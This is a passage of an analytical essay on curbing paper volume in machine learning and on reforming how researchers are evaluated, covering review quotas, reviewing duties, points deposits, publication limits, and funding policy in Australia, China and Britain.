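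A waiting period could greatly reduce the work of reviewing. In one of Fourie's examples, a paper can go to at most five venues and half of rejected authors resubmit after each rejection, so the average paper is submitted 1.94 times. If a waiting period cut the share who resubmit to a quarter, the average would fall to 1.33, and reviewers would have almost a third less to read. These shares are illustrations, since nobody has measured the real ones for machine learning.

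A waiting period also penalizes good papers that are rejected by chance. In a simulation that Arbuzov and colleagues fitted to the NeurIPS experiments, the present system rejected about one in four of the papers that ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%. Results in this field often go out of date in months, so such a paper could lose most of its value in a year's wait. The rule would do less damage if it covered only papers that every reviewer scored low, because the NeurIPS committees agreed most about clear rejections. Several conferences would also need to share records, or authors would just submit to the next one.

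A milder proposal is to have authors submit earlier reviews with their paper. For 2026, IJCAI asked authors to declare any rejection by a peer-reviewed conference in the previous 12 months and to upload the rejected version with the reviewers' comments. The new reviewers saw this material only in the discussion phase, after entering their own reviews, which kept their first opinions independent. By the formula for noisy reviews, combining three old reviews of an unchanged paper with three new ones would raise the correlation with its true quality from 0.74 to 0.84.

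Authors revise their papers, and an old complaint about a missing experiment can prejudice a reader even after the experiment has been run. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (Zhong, 2026) cites a study by Rao and colleagues in which machine-learning researchers favoured openness in peer review but worried about this bias against resubmitted papers. IJCAI's rule also depends on authors admitting to a rejection. ICLR's rejections are easier to check, because ICLR leaves rejected and withdrawn papers online with their reviews and reveals the authors' names. This publicity should also deter submissions, but evidently not strongly, since ICLR has kept growing. The effect of IJCAI's declaration can't be separated from the effects of its fee and eight-paper limit, which were in force at the same meeting.

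### Reviewing as the price of submitting

ICLR 2027 requires anyone on three or more submissions to review at least six papers, though area chairs and other organisers are exempt. Each submission also needs an author registered to review at least three papers, unless none of its authors has published at a listed venue. Authors on three or more submissions who don't finish their reviews on time may have their own submissions desk-rejected.

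The rule covers the reviewing needs of small groups fairly well. Three papers need nine reviews at three each, and an author on all three must supply six. But the duty stops growing at three papers. Someone on 20 papers, the most ICLR allows, also owes six reviews, so if none of their coauthors register, those papers need about 60 reviews and bring in only six. Because the fourth and later papers add no reviewing duty, the rule can't do much to deter prolific submitters.

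A reviewing duty that rises with each paper would make every extra submission take more of an author's time. Shah notes that since 2025 ACL Rolling Review has asked prolific authors to review in proportion to what they submit, and that it may desk-reject the papers of those who don't. The staged system of Arbuzov and colleagues would go further, requiring about 1.6 sessions of ranking summaries and 0.9 full reviews for each submission, or roughly 3.4 hours of work. Twenty papers would require 68 hours, which co-authors could share.

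Reviewing duties haven't stopped submissions from growing so far. ICLR required a reviewer for each submission at its 2025 meeting, and submissions still rose by 68% the following year. The number of reviews per paper also fell between the 2026 and 2027 meetings. It would probably have fallen further without the duty, but the policy covered every submission, so there is no comparison group to test this.

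Zhong calls universal compulsory reviewing "a slow-acting poison". Many authors contributed one specialised part to a paper and can't judge most other papers, and someone drafted against their will is likely to do the minimum. AAAI told its 2026 reviewers to do their best on papers outside their expertise. Since July 2025, ACL Rolling Review has let qualified authors ask for an exemption if they lack the right expertise. Zhong has no data showing that drafted reviewers write worse reviews, and Kuznetsov and colleagues found no consistent decline in the quality of review text. A conference could test whether drafted reviewers do worse by comparing their reviews with those of volunteers on the same papers.

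Penalties for bad reviewing have affected few people. In 2025, CVPR rejected 19 papers that it would otherwise have accepted, because an author had abandoned their reviews or written extremely poor ones. ICML 2026 used watermarks to catch reviewers who broke its ban on AI-written reviews. It flagged about 1% of reviews and desk-rejected about 2% of submissions, or nearly 500 papers. Zhong expects the method to catch fewer people as word of it spreads. It also can't detect careless reviews written by people, which are more common. Rejecting a paper also punishes co-authors who may have reviewed well.

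### Points instead of money

Zhong would replace these all-or-nothing penalties with a currency called OpenReview Points, after the website most of these conferences use for reviewing. In Zhong's made-up example, a standard review might earn 1 point, an emergency review 2, and recognition as an outstanding reviewer 3 more. Reviewers could spend 5 points to skip an assigned review duty, and authors could spend 50 to get an extra expert on a disputed paper or 100 for free registration. Reviewers would lose points if their colleagues and area chair agreed that a review was unacceptable, but they could appeal.

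The part that affects volume is a refundable deposit of perhaps 10 points per paper. The lead authors would get it back if the conference accepted the paper, or if the paper passed a bar for a fair attempt, such as not getting low scores from every reviewer. If each review earns one point and takes two hours, a failed paper would lose them the points from about 20 hours of reviewing. For most people that is a far heavier penalty than losing $100, and it weighs about as much on a company researcher as on a student. Zhong argues that points therefore work better than money, provided that nobody can buy them or give them away. A token system that Francia and colleagues proposed in May 2026 allows transfers, so that a mentor can supply a newcomer's tokens, and they acknowledge that people might offer authorship in return for tokens.

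Someone would have to balance the deposit against the reward for reviewing. If a paper gets three reviews, reviewing it creates 3 points, while a forfeited deposit destroys 10. Ignoring other earnings and spending, the field would eventually run out of points if more than 30% of papers forfeited their deposits. If almost none did, points would pile up until the deposit deterred nobody. Zhong suggests giving points expiry dates to deal with this buildup.

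Newcomers have few ways to earn points because conferences prefer reviewers who have published. Zhong would give them a starting balance and refund their first few submissions in full. This seems fair, but it would exempt many of the authors whose papers now strain the review system, such as those who submit to ACL Rolling Review without a publication record. Anyone able to open a second account would also get another starting balance.

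No conference has tried the scheme. Zhong thinks conferences should start with perks they already offer, such as free registration for the reviewers with the most points, so that organisers can compare the results with earlier years. That would still give them only a before-and-after comparison, which is all they have for almost every rule in use now. ACL Rolling Review, which runs several cycles a year, could get stronger evidence by requiring the deposit from a random half of lead authors in one cycle and comparing how many papers each half submits.

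## Changing how researchers are evaluated

Quotas, fees and deposits make submitting harder, but researchers are still rewarded for having many papers. Smaldino and McElreath open their paper on bad science with a remark by the biologist Terry McGlynn, who had served on several search committees and could not remember anybody looking at a candidate's papers. He said candidates were judged on the number of their papers and the prestige of the journals.

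Some reformers want researchers to publish fewer papers. Others want committees to look at only a few papers per person, but would still let researchers publish as many as they like.

### One paper a year, or a fixed number of words

Uta Frith, a psychologist known for research on autism, proposed a hard limit on how much researchers publish in an article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in January 2020. She would aim for one paper per person per year, and perhaps also limit how many grants one person can hold, according to Times Higher Education's *Restrict researchers to one paper a year, says UCL professor* (2019). Frith, who has some 351 publications, regrets the ones that were unoriginal or methodologically weak. She called the idea "utopian" and hoped it would start a debate. She recognized that the limit would be hard on fields with long author lists, and suggested that papers there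 name fewer authors and describe the other contributors' roles in a postscript.

In machine learning, shorter author lists would undo much of the limit's effect. ICML 2026 received 24,661 submissions from 76,159 people. If each person could sign only one paper, they could have submitted about 16,000 papers, or about a third fewer, at 4.75 authors per paper, the recent average for computer science on arXiv. With three authors per paper, they could have submitted more than 25,000, slightly more than they did. A limit covering all venues would reduce submissions more, because many of the same people also submit to NeurIPS and ICLR.

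Martinson (2017), in *Give Researchers a Lifetime Word Limit*, imagines giving each scientist a fixed number of words to publish over a career. Scientists would save their words for research that matters, write more concisely and take more care, since a retracted paper would waste part of the allowance. They would also be much less inclined to add their names to colleagues' papers.

A lifetime word limit would be easier on young researchers than an annual one. A student who needs three papers to get a job could use more of the words early and write less later. But a lifetime limit would do little to slow machine learning submissions soon, because so many of the field's authors are new and would take years to reach it.

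*Rationing lifetime word limit is a bad idea*, a reply on a Springer Nature website, raises practical problems with such a limit. Somebody would have to set and police it, and people would get better at evading it. Authors would have to decide whether a project was worth its words before knowing how it would turn out. The limit would also punish the few scientists who produce a large share of the useful work. The reply suggests letting researchers trade their allowances, as companies trade emission permits. Trading would let productive authors keep writing but, like a flat submission fee, would favor well-funded groups, which could buy more words.

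Martinson himself worries that authors short of words would publish only their positive findings, leaving others to explore dead ends that a negative result could have warned them about. Machine learning researchers already have little reason to write up a promising training method that didn't work, and they would have less if doing so used up their only paper of the year. Researchers at a NeurIPS 2019 workshop wanted to encourage other forms of scholarship instead, and their report, *Ideas for Improving the Field of Machine Learning* (2020), lists incentives for such work among the topics they discussed most.

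Small papers also have defenders. FEBS Network's *I've seen the future, and it's salami* points out that authors who have to fit a long story into one biology paper tend to leave out controls and details of their methods, or bury them in supplementary files, which makes the work harder to replicate. In *Let's publish everything* (2019), the statistician Andrew Gelman recommends doing that, though he still thinks reviewing is valuable. These are good objections to limiting what people may publish, but much weaker objections to a committee limiting what it reads.

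### Reading a few chosen papers

*Science in the Age of Selfies*, a 2016 essay by Donald and Stuart Geman, proposed that hiring and promotion committees drop numerical measures and judge candidates mainly on a few papers that the candidates choose. The Gemans, mathematicians whose work on image analysis influenced machine learning, expected researchers to respond by spending longer on each project and taking fewer minor roles in large teams.

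Some funders already worked this way. In 2010 the German Research Foundation, the country's main funder of university research, limited applicants to five papers in their CV, plus two related to the project for each year of funding they requested. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop reports in *Research funders need to embrace slow science* (deevybee, 2020) that most of Britain's major funders ask for a set number of top papers instead of a full CV. Britain's national research assessment, the Research Excellence Framework, also limits how many outputs universities can submit, normally asking for four per researcher in 2014 and an average of 2.5 per full-time post in 2021.

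Bishop argues that these rules disadvantage people who split their work into many small papers. That is plausible, but neither country's experience shows whether researchers wrote fewer papers as a result. The rules took effect for all applicants or universities at once, so there is no comparison group, and they limit only which papers researchers submit for evaluation, not how many they write.

In Britain, the clearer effect was on the kind of work universities submitted for assessment. Journal articles rose from 57% of the work submitted in 2001 to 77% in 2014, according to research cited in *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* (Purnell, 2019). The paper itself studies Indonesia, where promotion guidelines did not distinguish between journal articles and conference papers. The share of conference papers there rose far above the world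 norm, probably because they were quicker and easier to publish.

Judging researchers on a few papers weakens the reward for volume but does not remove it. Suppose the quality of a researcher's papers follows a normal distribution, and the researcher knows which are best. If they write ten papers and are judged on the best five, those five will average 0.74 standard deviations above their usual level. With twenty papers, the best five will average 1.21. Doubling output would double their score with a committee that counts papers, but it raises the average of their best five by slightly less than half a standard deviation. Writing ten papers is the better choice only if spending twice as long on each improves it by more than that. Higginson and Munafò's model supports a similar conclusion.

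Reading also takes time. A committee that reads five papers from each of 200 applicants, at an hour per paper, needs 1,000 hours. Reading only the ten finalists' papers takes 50, but the committee then needs a faster way to choose the finalists, and counting papers is about the fastest. A physicist who commented on deevybee's post says that quality assessment is often reduced to brand names, so that one paper in *Nature* or *Science* outweighs much else. In machine learning the brand name would be a conference like NeurIPS, where a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

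Another commenter thinks slow science is mainly an option for people with tenure, because doctoral students struggle to get their next job without any publications. Students therefore rush a few out before their three years are up, and responsible supervisors encourage it. In Bishop's experience, a long publication list helps young researchers less than they believe, at least in Britain. Neither has data, but a limit on what committees read ought to help students more than it hurts them. If a committee reads two papers per candidate, a student who has written two good ones can compete with someone who has written twelve, though the other candidate has more to choose from. A limit of one publication a year would not help students in this way, and it could stop their professor from being a coauthor on their papers. One Times Higher Education reader predicted that supervisors would then favour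 the students who write best and neglect others, including those working in a second language.

### Paying universities by the paper

Governments have changed the reward for publishing more often than they have limited publishing, and Australia is the most studied case. From 1995 it distributed part of universities' research money by a formula that included their number of publications. An article in *Nature* earned no more than one in an obscure journal. Butler (2004), in *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?*, calculates that a refereed article was worth A$761 to a university in 1996 and A$3,307 in 2002.

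The Australian government started collecting publication counts in 1993. Butler sorted the journals in a large citation index into four groups by how often their papers were cited, then tracked Australian universities' share of the world's papers in each group.

| Journals, by citations per paper | Change in share, 1981–85 to 1988–92 | Change in share, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most cited quarter | −2% | +28% |
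| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Least cited quarter | −4% | +100% |

Butler also checked other explanations. New universities accounted for less than a third of the extra papers, and staff numbers had grown no faster than before. Australia's hospitals, government agencies and national research organisation, which the formula did not cover, showed no similar change in trend over the same years. The comparison makes this fairly strong evidence that researchers publish more when their employers get paid for it.

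It is much less clear whether quality suffered. *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (Butler, 2003) reported that Australia fell from sixth to tenth among 11 developed countries in citation impact between 1988 and 1993. *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?* (van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom, 2017) repeated the analysis with longer time series and found that output and quality both rose after the policy. It concluded that if paying for output affected quality at all, the effect was positive.

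Australia had reached tenth place two years before publications entered the formula, which is a problem for Butler's argument. According to Purnell, Butler replies that universities knew the change was coming and responded early. That could explain part of a decline that began in 1988, but probably not most of it.

Some of the disagreement arises because average citations per paper can fall while total citations rise. Suppose a country publishes 100 papers in each of the four groups of journals, and papers in those groups receive 8, 4, 2 and 1 citations each, respectively. The average is 3.75. If the numbers of papers then grow by Butler's percentages, the average falls by 11% to 3.33, but total citations rise by a third. In this invented example, the extra papers bring diminishing returns but do no harm, so both sides could claim to be right. But van den Besselaar and colleagues also found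 that the average paper's impact had risen, so they and Butler disagree about the facts too.

Gareev and Peker (2023), in *Quantity versus quality in publication activity*, found that Russian regions from 2009 to 2021 published fewer papers per researcher when more of their papers were in top journals, but more per researcher when their papers were cited more relative to their field. These are correlations, so they can't show what a change in funding would do.

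Norway tried to avoid Australia's problem with a system, introduced in 2005, that rewarded publications in more prestigious outlets more highly. Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch (2016), in *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts?*, compared the two countries and found that Norway had neither a fall in impact nor a shift towards weaker journals. A reply in the same journal, *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?*, argues that the 2016 paper's own evidence contradicts its conclusion that Norway's model worked better.

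In 1999, the Australian government proposed dropping publications from the funding formula because counting them seemed to have increased volume at the expense of quality. This would have tested the effect of removing the reward, but the universities' association objected and the government gave in. Butler notes that many smaller universities depended on the publication count, which brought one of them over 40% of its money from the main fund. Australia has since abandoned the system, and a study of what universities published afterwards would be better evidence on the effect of removing the reward than any of the studies of its introduction.

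### China's cash rewards and the reform of 2020

Chinese universities paid researchers cash for publishing papers. The physics department at Nanjing University started around 1990, at $25 for each paper in an internationally indexed journal, and other institutions copied it. *Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) collected 168 such policies from 100 universities and found rewards from $30 to $165,000 per paper. China's international papers grew nearly 18-fold between 1995 and 2013, but its research spending grew 34-fold, so these totals don't show how much the cash contributed.

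In February 2020 two ministries tried to end the system, in response to public anger that Chinese scientists had announced early findings about the new coronavirus in foreign journals. They told institutions to stop paying cash for individual papers and to stop setting targets based on the index. Evaluators would instead judge basic researchers on "representative works", with a limit of five papers for an individual and 10 or 40 for a team (The Scholarly Kitchen, *Chinese Publishers React to New Policies on Research Evaluation*, 2020). At least a third of a researcher's papers had to appear in Chinese journals. Zhang and Sivertsen, in *The New Research Assessment Reform in China and Its Implementation*, summarise the new principle as an end to counting publications.

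Much of this reform, which looked like the largest test yet of judging researchers on a few papers, never reached the evaluation committees. Shu, Liu and Larivière (2022) found in *China's Research Evaluation Reform* that only 16 of the 31 provincial-level governments issued their own documents, and none of the 16 proposed anything to replace the old indicators. Some universities replaced the banned cash rewards with points for each paper, which they converted into salary at the end of the year. Times Higher Education reported in May 2022 that the reform had floundered (*China's promised research reform 'little more than PR exercise'*).

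Shu and colleagues also note that Chinese researchers published a record 590,649 internationally indexed papers in 2020. This is weak evidence about the reform's effect, because many of those papers must have been under way before February, and the pandemic prompted a great deal of research. Later totals would be hard to interpret too, because a fall could mean only that authors had sent their papers to Chinese journals instead.

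Many Chinese researchers thought counting papers was fairer than peer review, because they expected personal connections and seniority to bias reviewers. A committee that reads five papers per person can favour its friends more easily than one that counts publications, in China or elsewhere.

Australia raised the reward for publishing, China tried to lower it, and Britain and Germany restricted what assessors see. None of them limited how many papers researchers could publish and then measured the effect on the quality of their work. The cases are good evidence that researchers and universities respond to what evaluators count, but they don't show what researchers would do with the time if they wrote less.

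### Journals before conferences

Yoshua Bengio, who was on the ICLR board and NeurIPS's advisory board, wanted to change the order in which the field publishes. *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning* (Bengio, 2020) describes a calendar with a major deadline about every two months, and students who come two months before a deadline to ask for an idea they could finish in time. Bengio had the impression that doctoral students graduate with at least 50% more papers than they did 20 or 30 years ago. Fanelli and Larivière's counts suggest that longer author lists could explain much of that increase.

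Under Bengio's plan, authors would first send a paper to a journal that decides quickly. Each conference would then choose what to present from the papers the journal had accepted and scored, including ones a year or two old that were just gaining influence. Because authors couldn't be sure when a paper would be accepted, they would have less reason to rush out half-finished work for a particular date. Reviewers could spread their work over the year. The plan also separates the two judgments that ICLR's chairs describe, because the journal would check whether a paper is sound and the conference would decide whether it deserves attention.

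The main saving would come from not reviewing rejected papers again at each new conference. In Fourie's example, where the average paper goes to 1.94 venues, reviewing each paper once would avoid nearly half of the reviews. Journal reviewers often read several versions of the same paper, which would offset some of that saving. The journal would also have to handle all the papers now sent to conferences, and TMLR has already had to impose quotas.

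Parts of the plan already exist. ACL Rolling Review separates reviewing from the choice of conference, and NeurIPS invites a small number of journal papers to its meeting. Even if the whole plan were adopted, committees that evaluate researchers could count journal papers instead of conference papers, so it might improve the papers without reducing their number.

### Who moves first

AI tools have made the old reward easier to exploit. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (2026), Amit Harlev, a doctoral student in applied mathematics at Cornell, argues that mathematicians get credit for solving a significant problem first and very little for explaining the solution well. The best strategy is therefore to have AI solve as many problems as possible and to write up the solutions no better than necessary. When some mathematicians do this, the others are forced to do the same.

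Harlev calls this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two students want the same job, and the committee hires whoever has more papers. If both write two careful papers, each has an even chance. Either could win by writing six hasty ones while the other writes two, so both write six, and each still has an even chance but with worse papers. Harlev felt this pressure after using AI to solve an open problem about queues. Harlev spent three weeks with an adviser looking for a clearer proof, and partway through began to worry that someone else would publish first.

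Harlev wants hiring committees to use this year's job advertisements to name the activities they expect to stay valuable, and to give those activities real weight. Journals and conferences, Harlev argues, should do the same in their reviewing guidelines. Harlev thinks waiting for the whole discipline to agree would take too long, so the post leaves the list to each organisation.

One organisation may not achieve much by acting alone. A student who applies to twenty departments, nineteen of which count papers, still has almost as much reason to write many. The same problem arises between countries. One of Frith's critics in Times Higher Education predicted that a publication limit in the West would send researchers to China, which would never adopt one. This is a serious objection to a ban on publishing more than one paper a year, since a country that imposed it alone would bear all the disadvantages.

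A department that changes only how it hires risks much less, and it may even gain. If its competitors count papers, it can hire the people they pass over who have written two excellent ones. The risk is higher for a university whose ranking or budget depends on its total number of papers, as many smaller Australian universities found when they defended the formula. Doctoral students choose between one long project and four short ones years before they meet a hiring committee, so a department that starts reading papers without announcing it will hire differently but have little effect on what anyone writes.
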